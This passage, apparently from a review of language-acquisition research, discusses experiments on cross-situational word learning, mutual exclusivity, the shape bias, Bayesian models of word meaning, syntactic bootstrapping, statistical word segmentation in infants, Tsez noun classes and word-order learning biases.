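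Trueswell and colleagues then made the task easier by showing only two objects on some trials, so that a student who wrongly clicked on the door had only the bear to remember. Students still performed at chance on the next trial. Their eye movements showed no sign of memory either, since after a wrong guess they looked at the right object no more than at a randomly chosen wrong one. When students saw only two objects on every trial, their accuracy after a wrong guess was slightly above the chance level of 50 percent in two of the four rounds that could show it. Trueswell and colleagues thought this was probably an accident. Another group, who did not click until the fourth round, did about equally well, so having to choose does not seem to have created the effect.

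These results fit the single-guess method that Gleitman and Trueswell defend, which they call propose-but-verify. Stevens and colleagues point out that the strictest form of this method cannot be right, because a child who had learned *bat* at a baseball game would drop that meaning on a visit to the zoo and have to learn it again at the next game. The 21 percent figure is also weaker evidence for the method than it seems. A strict single-guess learner should score slightly below 20 percent after a wrong guess, because it clicks on its wrong object again if that object is still there. In simulations by Stevens and colleagues, it scored 18 or 19 percent. With only 15 students, the true human figure could be anywhere from about 17 to 25 percent, which is consistent with a faint memory of the other objects.

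### Memory for objects people did not choose

In *Cross-situational word learning in the right situations*, Dautriche and Chemla (2014) analysed their experiments by taking into account whether the wrongly guessed object was on the screen again. *Multiple components of statistical word learning are resource dependent* (Roembke and McMurray, 2021) reports that they then found improvement even after wrong guesses.

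Two proponents of propose-but-verify also found that people remember more than their latest guess. Koehne, Trueswell and Gleitman (2013), in *Multiple Proposal Memory in Observational Word Learning*, gave each of 16 invented words two possible meanings. One object, such as a television, was in view all six times the word came up, and another, such as a dog, was in view three of those times. No other object appeared with the word more than once. The final test left out the television and offered eight objects, including the dog. People chose the dog 25.4 percent of the time, compared with the 12.5 percent expected from random guessing.

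They did so reliably only if they had clicked on the dog the last time it appeared with the word. Otherwise they were at chance. Koehne and colleagues concluded that people store all their own guesses but not the scenes those guesses came from. A second experiment without clicking, which counted the object people looked at most as their guess, gave similar results. The conclusion may be right, but the comparison does not prove it. People may have clicked on the dog because they had already noticed it more than the other objects, and would then have remembered it better even without clicking.

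Yurovsky and Frank (2014), in *An Integrative Account of Constraints on Cross-Situational Learning*, avoided this problem by building the second trial from each person's first choice. They tested 1,196 adults online. Each person heard eight invented words twice and chose from two, three, four or eight unfamiliar objects each time. For half of the words, the second trial showed the object the person had chosen, along with new ones. For the other half, it showed an object the person had seen but not chosen, again among new ones. A strict single-guess learner would perform at chance on this second group of words.

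People were above chance in every condition, even with eight objects and eight trials between the two uses of a word, but they always remembered the chosen object better. Memory for the chosen object depended mostly on how long people had to wait, while memory for the unchosen objects depended mostly on how many there were, as one would expect if people divide a limited amount of attention among them. To check that people weren't just picking the one object they had seen before, Yurovsky and Frank repeated the experiment with a new word on the second trial. People then responded differently, so they had linked the unchosen object to the word and not just found it familiar.

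This is the strongest evidence in the dispute, because it comes from many more people and does not depend on sorting trials by whether people were right. It also suggests a reason Trueswell and colleagues found so little memory. Their students waited longer between uses of a word, and the wrong objects on the second trial had also appeared with other words, so the right one did not stand out as it did when the other objects were new. Smith and colleagues had already found that people eliminate meanings rigorously when there are few of them, but use a rougher method based on frequency when there are many or when other words come in between. People seem to store one meaning well and a few others poorly, which makes them neither global nor local learners.

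Some of this knowledge is too weak to affect people's choices at first. Roembke and McMurray describe an experiment by Yurovsky, Fricker and colleagues in which people trained on a set of words and then trained again on the ones they had scored at chance on. They learned these words faster than new ones.

The strong effect of the previous guess doesn't need to come from deliberate checking. Pigeons show it too, in a task that imitates word learning. Roembke and McMurray suggest that choosing an object may strengthen its association with the word more than merely seeing it does. In their earlier data, whether a person's last guess was right and how often they had heard the word each separately predicted whether they would be right.

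### Children and adults

Most of these experiments tested students, and children may learn differently. The evidence for a single guess is stronger in young children than in adults. Woodard, Gleitman and Trueswell found it in two- and three-year-olds in 2016. Wang, Luo and Li found in *Four‐ and six‐year‐old children track a single meaning* that older children also remember one meaning when it is clear what the speaker refers to, whether the pictures show familiar animals or invented objects.

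This would make sense if memory is the main limit. Vlach and Johnson (2013), in *Memory constraints on infants' cross-situational statistical learning*, studied such limits in infants. *What have we learned from 15 years of research* (Roembke, Simonetti and colleagues, 2023), a review of experiments, reports that memory may be a better predictor than age or vocabulary of how well children between two and six learn in these tasks. It also describes an experiment in which four-year-olds learned more if their first pairings were right, while young adults learned more if theirs were wrong. Nobody has a good explanation for this difference, but it is a reason not to treat adults as stand-ins for children.

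Even so, the ability is widespread. The review lists successes with late-talking children, children with autism, older adults and people with amnesia. In some groups, many individuals learned nothing. For example, seven of 16 people with aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain damage, stayed at chance in a simple version of the task. Researchers also found no learning in an isolated community in Papua New Guinea, probably because people there were unfamiliar with laboratory tasks.

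### Wrong pairings that linger

The eliminative learner in the proofs never returns to a meaning it has ruled out, but eye movements suggest that people who have learned a word still keep a trace of a competing meaning. In an earlier experiment by Roembke and McMurray, each invented word always appeared with its own object, and on 60 percent of trials it also appeared with one particular wrong object. People who clicked on the right object still glanced at this frequent wrong object more than at the others.

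Roembke and McMurray (2025), in *Unlearning Incorrect Associations in Word Learning*, asked what it takes to unlearn a wrong association between a word and an object. In each of two experiments, about 40 adults first met every word with two objects, its real meaning and a decoy. They then learned the real meanings with feedback while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They soon stopped looking at decoys they had met only a few times with the word, but kept looking at those they had met more often, even after they were answering almost perfectly. The wrong association also weakened for decoys that never appeared alongside the right object during training, so people did not have to see a decoy and reject it to unlearn it.

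These results are evidence against a learner that stores only one guess, because such a learner would have nothing to unlearn. They are weaker evidence about how children learn words, since children rarely get feedback on every guess. Still, they show that a person can choose the right meaning every time while other meanings remain active, which a test that records only choices would miss.

### What the pictures leave out

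The picture experiments show that people can combine information from ambiguous trials, but not that they learn a vocabulary this way. Experimenters taught people six to 18 words at a time, usually tested them minutes later, and seldom checked whether they remembered the words the next day. In most of these experiments the right object was in view whenever its name was presented, which is not true of ordinary conversation. People also usually learn better when a teacher shows them an object and names it.

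A more basic limit is that the experimenters had already solved most of Quine's problem by showing a handful of whole objects on a blank background. In a real room, a new word might refer to a shoe, its lace, its colour, its owner or the act of putting it on. Medina and colleagues argue that storing every scene and looking for what they share would mislead a learner in such settings, because almost all scenes share something vague, such as a thing in view or a person looking. In earlier experiments, they found that people who saw many scenes for the same word in a row drifted towards more abstract guesses.

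Comparing scenes cannot explain why people mostly avoid guessing that a word for cats means "animal" or "pet", since every scene with a cat also contains an animal and a pet. At the end of each experiment by Trueswell and colleagues, students said in their own words what the invented words meant. More than 95 percent of the answers were at the level of "cat" or "door", because the students already preferred meanings at that level before the experiment.

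## Experiments on what narrows a word's possible meanings

Psychologists study the source of preferences like the students' for "cat" over "animal" by giving young children one new word at a time and seeing what they think it means.

### Whole objects and second names

Two of the best-known preferences come from experiments with three-year-olds that Ellen Markman and Gwyn Wachtel published in 1988. When an adult used an invented word for an object the children had no name for, they took it to mean the whole object rather than a conspicuous part of it. If they already knew the object's name, they tended to take the invented word for a part or a property instead. In the usual test of mutual exclusivity, the preference for one name per object, a child sees a familiar object and an unfamiliar one, such as a ball and a whisk, and an adult says "Show me the dax". Most children pick the whisk.

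The two preferences work best together. A child who assumed every new word named a whole object would never learn *handle* or *turquoise*. But if the child already knows *ball* and hears someone call a ball *turquoise*, they can infer that the word means something other than the whole object, perhaps its colour.

Experiments with three-year-olds can't show whether the preference for whole objects is built in. Children of that age know hundreds of words, many of them names for solid objects, and could have learned the preference from those. The evidence on mutual exclusivity is better because it includes tests of infants. In 2003 Justin Halberda found that when infants heard a new word, 14-month-olds favoured a familiar object over a new one, 16-month-olds had no preference, and 17-month-olds favoured the new object.

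Lewis, Cristiano and colleagues (2020), in *The role of developmental change and linguistic experience in the mutual exclusivity effect*, combined 146 measurements from 48 papers. On average, children scored 1.27 standard deviations above chance, a very large effect for psychology, and the effect grew with age. Lewis and colleagues also tested 154 two- and three-year-olds on a tablet. The children chose the strange object 84 percent of the time when the other object was familiar. Those with larger vocabularies did better, and age made no reliable difference once the researchers took vocabulary into account. In a second experiment, giving children more experience with the other object's name made the effect stronger.

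This could mean that children learn from their vocabulary that things have one name each. Or they may be inclined to think so from the start, but need to know the word *ball* well before they can rule out the ball. *Children's level of word knowledge predicts their exclusion of familiar objects* (Grassmann, Schulze and Tomasello, 2015) gives some support to the second explanation. It compared names that German children aged two to four could say with names they only understood, and found that the better children knew an object's name, the more likely they were to rule the object out. But this can't be the full explanation, because Lewis and colleagues found that the effect also grows with age when both objects are new and the child has only just learned a name for one of them.

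Bilingual children offer another test, since they hear two names for most things. In the 12 measurements of multilingual children that Lewis and colleagues combined, the effect was only 0.57 and might have been zero. Several later studies found no difference between monolingual and bilingual children. One of the more careful ones, *When Language Background Does Not Matter* (Bleijlevens, Ciesla and Behne, 2025), compared 37 monolingual and 37 bilingual three-year-olds, all with German as a first language. A cartoon bear asked for an *ergi* or a *sude* when a car and an unfamiliar object were on the tables. Both groups did equally well, and both still knew the word five minutes later, when they had to choose among four objects. Each child made only one choice of this kind, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Equal performance would not be surprising, though, because a bilingual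 child can expect one name per thing within each language.

Children can choose the right object for a new word without learning the word. In a 2008 study by Jessica Horst and Larissa Samuelson, two-year-olds usually chose the new object but did poorly when tested on the same word five minutes later. Bredemann and Vlach (2021), in *Where's the Advantage*, found that preschoolers and adults remembered words no better after working them out by mutual exclusivity than in other ways. The proofs that mutual exclusivity speeds up learning assume that learners remember every meaning they work out, but young children often forget them.

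### What the speaker is attending to

Dare Baldwin showed in the 1990s that children of about 18 months use a speaker's gaze to work out what a new word refers to. When an adult looks into a bucket and says "Look, a fep!", a child who was busy with something else checks where the adult is looking and decides that the fep is in the bucket. A learner who only counted which objects were in view when the word was spoken would have linked it to the wrong object.

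Children also use other signs of what a speaker intends. Tomasello and Michelle Barton had an adult say "Let's glip the doll", perform one action and say "Oops!", then perform another and say "There!" Children took *glip* to mean the second action. In another task by Bleijlevens and colleagues, the bear saw one unfamiliar object and left, and a second one appeared while it was away. When the bear came back and exclaimed that there was a *sude* on the table, three-year-olds usually chose the object that was new to it, and did so more often than adults.

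Some psychologists explain mutual exclusivity in the same way, saying the child reasons that an adult who wanted the ball would have said *ball*. Others doubt that toddlers reason about intentions, and suggest that a speaker's movements draw the child's attention to the right place. Baldwin's result fits both views. It also doesn't show that the skill is innate, because 18 months is long enough to learn that people tend to look at what they are talking about. A child can use gaze, like pointing, to work out which thing the speaker means, but not whether a word means the rabbit, its ears or its colour.

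### Shape, and how toddlers can learn to rely on it

In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones gave two-year-olds an invented name for a new object and tested which other objects they would call by it. The children preferred objects of the same shape over objects of the same texture or size. This shape bias suits words like *cup* and *hammer*, but not *sand* or *animal*.

In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) tested whether children can learn the shape bias. For nine weeks, 17-month-olds repeatedly played with unfamiliar objects and heard their names, and objects with the same name always had similar shapes. The children came to expect this of names in general, so they extended new names by shape too. They also began to learn object names much faster outside the laboratory. This is the best evidence that a bias can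 help children learn words not taught in the experiment. It doesn't prove that other children acquire the bias in the same way, because they hear names for many kinds of things, and no experimenter selects those things.

Other evidence suggests that experience matters. Children show the shape bias mainly when they extend names, and less when they judge which things are alike, though some researchers dispute this. Speakers of Tsimane' in Bolivia, who have less experience with manufactured things than Americans, showed a weaker bias in one comparison. This makes sense if children learn the bias from objects such as hammers, which vary in colour and size but nearly all have the same shape. Preschoolers will also go by function instead of shape when they see what an object is for and its function explains its structure.

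The full analysis in *Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias* (Abdelrahim and Frank, 2024) combines 71 papers and gives an average effect of 0.55 standard deviations, less than half the figure for mutual exclusivity. The bias did not reliably grow with age, which is a problem for the view that children develop it as they learn words. But only about 12 percent of the data came from children under two, the age at which growth would be easiest to see. Small studies tended to report larger effects, perhaps because journals preferred positive results, so the true average may be lower. 405 of the 486 measurements came from English, too many for a fair comparison of languages.

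### A learner that discovers which property matters

In 2007 Charles Kemp, Amy Perfors and Joshua Tenenbaum showed how a statistical learner could acquire a shape bias. Their hierarchical Bayesian model estimates what each named category is like, for example that *daxes* are round. At a higher level, it estimates how much the members of any category tend to resemble each other in shape, colour and so on. This higher-level estimate is an overhypothesis, like the idea that the main word of a phrase comes first.

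The model represents each overhypothesis by a number, α. If α for shape is close to zero, things with the same name nearly always have the same shape. If it is large, they vary almost as much as things in general. Suppose there are ten equally common shapes and ten equally common colours. The probability that two things with the same name match in one of these properties is then

(1 + α/10) / (1 + α),

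which is about 92 percent if α is 0.1 and 18 percent if α is 10. To keep the example small, suppose a child considers only these two values and at first finds them equally likely. The child then expects two daxes to have the same shape 55 percent of the time, and the same colour 55 percent of the time.

Now the child hears four new names, each for two objects that match in shape but not in colour. The four matches in shape are (0.918/0.182)⁴, or about 650, times as probable if α for shape is 0.1 rather than 10. The four mismatches in colour are 10,000 times as probable if α for colour is 10 rather than 0.1. The child then hears a fifth name for a single object with a new shape and colour, and expects another object with that name to have the same shape 92 percent of the time and the same colour 18 percent of the time. The first eight objects have given the child a strong shape bias that applies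 to new names.

The full model considers every positive value of α and also learns how common each shape and colour is. Kemp and colleagues gave it data like those in the nine-week training study, and it extended new names to things of the same shape, as the toddlers had. An expanded version could sort categories into kinds, and so learn that names for solid things depend on shape while names for substances depend on material.

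Kemp and colleagues gave the model a list of properties and specified which objects matched in each. They also built in the assumptions that each name picks out a category and that categories of one kind resemble each other in how much their members vary. The model therefore explains how a child could learn that shape matters, but not how the child comes to see shape as a property separate from colour. None of this built-in knowledge is obviously specific to language. The sound of *fep* gives no clue to its meaning, but the child can use what it has learned about other names to narrow down what kind of meaning the word has.

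### One Dalmatian or three

A child who hears someone call a Dalmatian a *fep* has to decide whether the word means "Dalmatian", "dog" or "animal". Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, proposed that people decide by weighing how natural each meaning is against how well it explains the examples.

The possible meanings came from people's judgments of similarity. Twenty-two students rated how similar pairs of pictures of animals, vegetables and vehicles were, on a scale from 1 to 9. A computer then joined the most similar pictures into clusters, and the clusters into larger ones, to form a tree. Nearly every cluster counted as a possible meaning, so "Dalmatian", "dog", "mammal" and "animal" were included, but "any dog except a Labrador" was not. Clusters that stood out clearly from the pictures around them received a higher prior. For example, the prior for dogs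 was proportional to 0.131, and the prior for a smaller cluster of mostly white dogs to 0.023.

The likelihood comes from the size principle. If a speaker picks examples at random from everything the word covers, the probability of any *n* examples that fit hypothesis *h* is

P(examples | *h*) = (1 / size of *h*)ⁿ.

Suppose "fep" could mean "Dalmatian", "dog" or "animal", with equal priors, and there are two Dalmatians, four dogs (including the Dalmatians) and eight animals (including the dogs). After one Dalmatian is called a fep, the likelihoods are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so the probabilities are 57 percent for "Dalmatian", 29 percent for "dog" and 14 percent for "animal". The probability that another kind of dog is also a fep is the sum of the last two, 43 percent. After three Dalmatians, the likelihoods are 1/8, 1/64 and 1/512, and that probability falls to 12 percent. The second and third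 Dalmatians fit all three meanings, but they count against "dog" just as a run of rabbits counts against "animal".

Xu and Tenenbaum tested the 22 students with pictures and 36 three- and four-year-olds with toys. A puppet who spoke another language had picked out one or three objects, and the participants had to find the others with the same name. The table compares their choices, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles, with the worked example.

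| Examples and learner | Extends the name to the same narrow kind (Dalmatians) | To other members of the everyday kind (dogs) | To other members of the broad class (animals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example: worked example | 100% | 43% | 14% |
| One example: children | 96% | 40% | 17% |
| One example: adults | 96% | 76% | 9% |
| Three of a narrow kind: worked example | 100% | 12% | 1% |
| Three of a narrow kind: children | 94% | 6% | 0% |
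| Three of a narrow kind: adults | 95% | 16% | 1% |

The sizes in the worked example are crude, so its closeness to the children's figures is partly luck. The important result is the drop from one example to three. A learner that always chose the smallest meaning that fits would have kept to Dalmatians from the start, and one that only eliminated meanings would not have narrowed its guess at all. The children heard the word three times in both conditions, applied either to a single toy or to three different toys, so they must have been counting examples rather than repetitions of the word.

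After seeing one example of a new word, adults extended the word to the everyday category, such as dogs, much more often than children did. Xu and Tenenbaum's model matched the adults almost perfectly when they made the priors of "dog", "truck" and "pepper" ten times as high, but this did not improve its match with the children. They suggest that people acquire the preference for everyday categories as they learn how others use words.

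This account needs the tree to limit the possible meanings. A set of 24 toys has 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, subsets. If every subset were an equally likely meaning, the size principle would always favour the one containing only the examples, and the learner would never extend a word to anything new. But Xu and Tenenbaum collected the similarity ratings for the tree after the word-learning task, and asked people to judge by the features that had mattered to them in that task. People's choices in the task may therefore have influenced the tree that is supposed to explain them. Xu and Tenenbaum also used the adults' tree to model the children.

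Other researchers have questioned whether people compute with the size principle. In 2011 John Spencer and colleagues showed the examples one at a time instead of side by side, and people extended the words more broadly. Six examples shown this way narrowed their guesses no more than three did. Under the size principle, timing shouldn't matter and six examples should narrow guesses far more than three. Molly Lewis and Michael Frank then ran 12 experiments, published in 2018, and found that people do narrow their guesses after three examples, whether the examples appear together or one at a time.

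In *Word learning as category formation*, Caplan (2025) reanalysed the data from those 12 experiments and found that timing has its own effect. The number of examples had a much larger effect, with a coefficient of 4.95 against 1.09 for timing. Both effects appeared only in the first half of each experiment. By the second half, people gave narrow answers whatever they saw, probably because they had worked out what the task was about.

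Caplan proposes a learner that builds one meaning from the features it notices and revises it only when necessary. When three Dalmatians are in view together, the learner has three chances to notice their spots. When they appear one by one, it has often settled on "dog" before the second arrives. This explains both effects without the learner comparing a large set of hypotheses. Xu and Tenenbaum meant their model to describe which inferences are reasonable, not the steps people take to reach them, so an effect of timing doesn't refute it. The result with six examples is more damaging to the model, because people who had seen three in sequence still had room to narrow their guesses.

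### Verbs and the sentences around them

Neither shape nor a preference for whole objects helps much with verbs, because actions blend into one another and end quickly. Even when children hear verbs for visible actions, such as *run* and *push*, in daily life, the action is happening only about half the time. Comparing scenes cannot separate some pairs of verbs, such as *chase* and *flee*, because whenever one person chases another, the other flees.

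Lila Gleitman argued that children get the missing information from grammar, a process called syntactic bootstrapping. Roger Brown had found in 1957 that children who heard "Do you know what a sib is?" took *sib* to be a thing, while those who heard "Do you know what it means to sib?" took it to be an action. In a design Letitia Naigles introduced in 1990, a child sees two scenes side by side, for example a duck pushing a bunny and the two of them waving. The child hears either "The duck is gorping the bunny" or "The duck and the bunny are gorping", and the experimenter measures which scene the child looks at longer. In a similar experiment, children of 19 and 21 months who heard "She is gorping her" looked more at one woman turning another on a swivel chair than at a woman bouncing alone on a ball.

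Cao and Lewis (2021), in *Quantifying the syntactic bootstrapping effect in verb learning*, combined 60 such measurements from 849 English-speaking children. The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the figure for mutual exclusivity and about the same as for cross-situational learning. It was reliable only for sentences with an object, such as "The girl is daxing the boy". This makes sense because "The girl is daxing" could describe a girl jumping or a girl patting a boy, while the longer sentence fits only the patting. The effect did not grow with age, which is what one might expect if children are born ready to match the nouns in a sentence to the participants in an event. Even a small effect could be useful, because the proofs about word learning show that a weak ranking of possible meanings is enough if it favours the true one across many uses of the word.

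*Seeking Meaning* (2025) shows how the grammar of one sentence can combine with evidence from several scenes. Adults again guessed a missing verb, this time in clips from a camera on a toddler's head. Hearing only that the parent can do something to a toy dog's tail already leaves few options, such as *move*, *shake* and *wag*. When people saw several clips of the same verb in a row, the surrounding words quickly reduced the possible meanings, and comparing the clips then refined their guesses. These adults knew the other words in the sentence, though, while a toddler may know only one or two of them.

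Grammar gives children information about new words that a list of names would not. Once a child knows what it means for a verb to have an object, that knowledge applies to every new verb. For example, the child can tell *chase* from *flee* by who is the subject. To use this knowledge, the child must already be able to pick out words in running speech and know how the language marks who did what to whom. English mainly uses word order for this, and many other languages use endings.

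## Experiments on how people learn word boundaries and grammatical patterns

Words are hard to pick out of fluent speech because speakers don't reliably pause between them. Parents rarely say a word on its own to an infant, and languages differ in which syllables they stress, so a newborn cannot know which syllables begin words.

### Two minutes of syllables

Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants*, tested whether infants could find words by tracking which syllables follow which. The useful quantity is the transitional probability from a syllable X to a syllable Y:

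transitional probability = (times Y follows X) / (times X occurs)

The probability that one syllable follows another tends to be high inside a word and low across the gap between two words. In the phrase *pretty baby*, *ty* follows *pre* more reliably than *ba* follows *ty*.

In the first experiment, 24 eight-month-olds heard two minutes of synthetic speech made up of four invented words, including *bidaku* and *padoti*. Each word occurred 45 times, in random order but never twice in a row, with no pauses or changes of stress. The syllable *da* followed *bi* all 45 times, so the transitional probability from *bi* to *da* was 45/45 = 1. Any of the other three words could follow *bidaku*, so *pa* followed *ku* about 15 times, a transitional probability of about 15/45 = 0.33.

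The infants then heard one three-syllable string at a time, repeated for as long as they kept looking at a blinking light. They listened to the invented words for 7.97 seconds on average and to the same syllables in new orders for 8.85 seconds. Infants who know something well often prefer what is new, so these infants had probably learned the words. Another 24 infants took a harder test with "part-words" such as *pigola*, which joined the end of one word (*daropi*) to the start of another (*golatu*). They had heard *pigola* in the stream, but they still listened longer to part-words than to words (7.60 seconds versus 6.77).

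These infants had heard each word about three times as often as each part-word, so they could have been counting whole strings. In a 1998 follow-up, *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, infants had heard the test words and part-words equally often, and they still told them apart when only the transitional probabilities differed.

In a commentary in the same issue of *Science* as the 1996 paper, Bates and Elman used the result against a common argument for innate grammar. The argument was that neural networks could learn linguistic regularities from very large samples, but infants lacked the memory and attention to do the same. Saffran and colleagues claimed less, writing that it was premature to say how much of an infant's knowledge comes from innate mechanisms, and that some of it might come from "innately biased statistical learning mechanisms" instead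 of innate knowledge. They also left open whether this learning ability was specific to language.

The result weakens the claim that infants learn too poorly to get much from experience. It has little direct bearing on Universal Grammar, because no one thinks the words of English are innate, and a child who has found the words still needs the rules for combining them. A stream in which every word has three syllables is also much easier to divide than real speech, which is full of one-syllable words.

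Later experiments found the same kind of learning with musical tones, with visual shapes and in other species, so the ability is probably domain-general. But Aslin and Saffran (2025), in *Statistical learning*, point out that a learner could compute infinitely many statistics from any input, such as counts of adjacent syllables, of syllables two places apart, or of vowels alone. They conclude that biases, whether evolved or learned, must limit what learners count. Some of these limits come from the learner's own progress, since a child who has found some words can start tracking sequences of words. Infants also extend a pattern more broadly if they have heard many different examples of it.

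### Children who neglect the better clue

If biases limit what children count, children should sometimes neglect useful statistics. Gagliardi and Lidz found a case of this in Tsez, a language with about 6,000 speakers in the Caucasus (*Statistical Insensitivity in the Acquisition of Tsez Noun Classes*, 2014). Every Tsez noun belongs to one of four classes, somewhat like genders in French, and the class determines the first sound of many verbs and adjectives. "Good" is *igu* with the word for "boy", *jigu* with "girl", *bigu* with "cat" and *rigu* with "soup".

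A child learning Tsez could guess the class of a new noun from its meaning or its sound. Gagliardi and Lidz transcribed about six hours of speech to two Tsez toddlers and found that words for animals were almost always in class 3, while nouns beginning with *r* were in class 4 only 61 percent of the time. Meaning is therefore the better clue to the class of an unfamiliar animal whose name begins with *r*.

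To see which clue people use to classify nouns, the researchers had them tell a cartoon character whether to eat various things. The Tsez verb for "eat" changes with the class of the thing eaten, so people revealed how they had classified each noun without knowing that the researchers were testing this.

| Age group | New nouns, only meaning gives a clue: classified by meaning | New nouns, sound and meaning conflict: classified by meaning | Real nouns with a misleading sound: classified correctly |
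|---|---|---|---|
| 4–7 years | 54% | 38% | 42% |
| 8–12 years | 65% | 53% | 47% |
| Adults | 53% | 55% | 71% |

The younger children could use meaning, but they often went by a word's sound when the two conflicted. They even misclassified familiar words such as *recenoj*, "ant", which begins with *r* but is in class 3. The evidence comes from only ten younger children, 12 older ones and ten adults. The researchers excluded another 20 children, mostly because they misclassified very common words, often by putting everything in one class. Similar preferences for sound in children learning French, German, Russian and other languages make the result more credible.

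Children might neglect meaning because they fail to encode it or are biased against using it. Gagliardi, Feldman and Lidz (2017), in *Modeling Statistical Insensitivity*, compared these explanations by adding faults to a Bayesian learner. Without faults, the learner nearly always classified new animals by meaning. In one faulty version, the learner had stored the meanings of known words badly. In another, it encoded the pictures in the experiment wrongly, for example by not recognising an invented animal as an animal. In a third, it had stored the meanings correctly but sometimes did not use them when choosing a class.

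Poor storage could explain the children's guesses only if 95 percent of the relevant meanings were lost. If a child has learned ten words for animals, all in class 3, but has not registered that five of them name animals, the other five are still all in class 3. Being an animal therefore still predicts the class perfectly. Lost meanings change the child's guesses only when almost no examples are left, and it is hard to believe that six-year-olds don't know that cows are animals.

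The other two versions fitted much better, one when the learner misperceived 61 percent of the pictures and the other when it ignored meaning in 64 percent of its decisions. Misperception fitted slightly better, but Gagliardi and colleagues doubt it, because the children commented on the strange animals and made the same errors with real words. When they combined poor storage with ignoring meaning, the best fit included no poor storage. This favours a bias towards ignoring meaning over a failure of storage, though they did not test that bias combined with misperception. All the versions also underestimated how often children chose class 4, so something else was affecting the children's choices.

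### Where a preference for sound could come from

The bias toward classifying nouns by sound need not be innate. Children hear the sounds of words before they know what the words mean, so they may build their first noun classes from sounds and revise them slowly. They may also expect a change in the sound of a verb to depend on the sound of the noun. This expectation could be knowledge about language or a general assumption that similar things go together.

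Experiments with artificial languages can separate these possibilities, because the experimenter controls which clue learners meet first and how reliable it is. Culbertson, Gagliardi and Smith had found that adults relied on whichever clue they met first, and argued that early exposure to sound could explain children's preference for it. Culbertson, Jarvinen and colleagues then tested six- and seven-year-olds in *Do children privilege phonological cues in noun class learning?* (2018). The children learned invented names for aliens and planets, with two plural markers. They learned the system equally well whether only the noun's meaning or only its vowels determined the marker.

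In the next experiment, sound and meaning were both reliable clues during training. For example, all the aliens might have names like *mipi* and all the planets names like *pata*. The test then included planets with names like *mipi*. Seventeen of 20 adults followed the meaning, compared with five of 20 children. Fourteen children mostly followed the sound. The main statistical analysis did not show that conflicting clues affected children and adults differently, but two simpler analyses did.

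Another 40 children received one clue before the other. Hearing the names before seeing any pictures made them rely more on sound, and seeing the pictures first made them rely on it less. In the fuller report, *Children's sensitivity to phonological and semantic cues during noun class learning*, Culbertson, Jarvinen and colleagues (2019) concluded, contrary to their expectations, that early exposure and a bias towards sound both contribute to this reliance.

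The remaining bias could still come from the children's first language. The English plural ending sounds different in *cats*, *dogs* and *horses* because it depends on the noun's last sound, not its meaning. A child who knows this might expect new plural markers to work the same way. Testing children whose own language chooses plurals by meaning would help settle the question.

### Word orders that learners prefer

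A bias shared by all learners could also help explain why some grammatical patterns are common across languages and others rare. Joseph Greenberg noticed in 1963 that languages seldom put adjectives before nouns but numerals after them. The table gives the share of languages with each combination in a sample of 851 languages with fixed orders.

| Position of adjective and numeral | Example in English words | Share of languages |
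|---|---|---|
| Both before the noun | *red birds*, *three birds* | 27% |
| Both after the noun | *birds red*, *birds three* | 52% |
| Adjective after, numeral before | *birds red*, *three birds* | 17% |
| Adjective before, numeral after | *red birds*, *birds three* | 4% |

Culbertson, Smolensky and Legendre (2012), in *Learning biases predict a word order universal*, taught American students miniature languages that followed one of these patterns 70 percent of the time and the opposite order 30 percent of the time. A learner that copied its input would reproduce those proportions. People tend to make irregular input more regular, so the experimenters looked for a bias by measuring which patterns people regularised most.

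Students readily regularised the two consistent patterns, in which adjectives and numerals are on the same side of the noun. They regularised the rare fourth pattern somewhat less than the third, mainly because they were reluctant to put numerals after nouns. Culbertson and colleagues modelled these preferences as a Bayesian prior, and argued that the preference against the fourth pattern was specific to language.

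Goldberg (2013), in *Substantive learning bias or an effect of familiarity?*, thinks the students could have brought that preference from English. English speakers often put adjectives after nouns or pronouns, as in *something blue*, but hardly ever put numerals there, except in phrases like *the stairs two at a time*. In a 450-million-word corpus, Goldberg found roughly 25,000 cases of *something* followed by an adjective and only about 200 of these numeral phrases. Some students probably also knew Spanish or Hebrew, which follow the third pattern. Culbertson and colleagues had asked the students about other languages, but only 23 replied.

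Goldberg's explanation covers the difference between the third and fourth patterns. It doesn't explain why students readily learned *birds three* when adjectives also followed the noun. For that, Goldberg accepts a general preference for consistency, since one rule is easier to learn than two. But English is also consistent, so even this preference could come from the students' first language.

Children and speakers of other languages provide better evidence. In *Harmonic biases in child learners*, Culbertson and Newport found that children also preferred consistent orders, and more strongly than adults. In *A learning bias for word order harmony*, Culbertson, Franck and colleagues (2020) found that French- and Hebrew-speaking children preferred consistent orders. Both languages usually put numerals before the noun and adjectives after it, so children copying their first language would have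 preferred inconsistent orders.

The preference could therefore come from general cognition. Experimenters have tested this by presenting similar patterns in non-linguistic material, and found signs of a general preference for simplicity. But that preference may need categories specific to language to apply to. In one pair of experiments, English and Chinese speakers preferred languages in which verbs and prepositions were on the same side of the words that depend on them. They showed no preference for languages in which verbs and their dependents came in the same order as nouns and their adjectives, and the world's languages show no tendency to match those orders either.

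Learners also prefer to keep adjectives closer to the noun than words like *this*. In 2014 Culbertson and David Adger taught English speakers phrases like *mug red* and *mug this*, then asked for both modifiers at once. Most people chose *mug red this*, which keeps the adjective next to the noun, over *mug this red*, which keeps the English order of the modifiers. This could still be a habit from English, which also puts the adjective next to the noun. *A Universal Cognitive Bias in Word Order* (2024) reports a test of people who speak only Kîîtharaka, a Bantu language of Kenya in which words like *this* come between the noun and its adjectives. They had the same preference as English speakers, so a habit from the first language is an unlikely explanation. The design does not show whether the bias is specific to language, because people may also think of redness as more closely tied to a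 mug than its location is.

English speakers judge two sequences to be more alike when they differ at the end than when they differ at the beginning. This bias was thought to be universal, which could explain why suffixes are more common than prefixes across languages. But speakers of Kîîtharaka, which has many prefixes, made the opposite judgments.

### Rules that no language has

No known language places a word by counting, for example by always putting *not* after the third word of a sentence, so researchers cannot test such rules on people whose native language has them. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso and colleagues scanned the brains of German speakers while teaching them real rules of Italian or Japanese and invented rules of this kind, using the same vocabulary. The participants learned both. Activity in Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe that is important for language, increased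 as they improved on the real rules but not as they improved on the invented ones.

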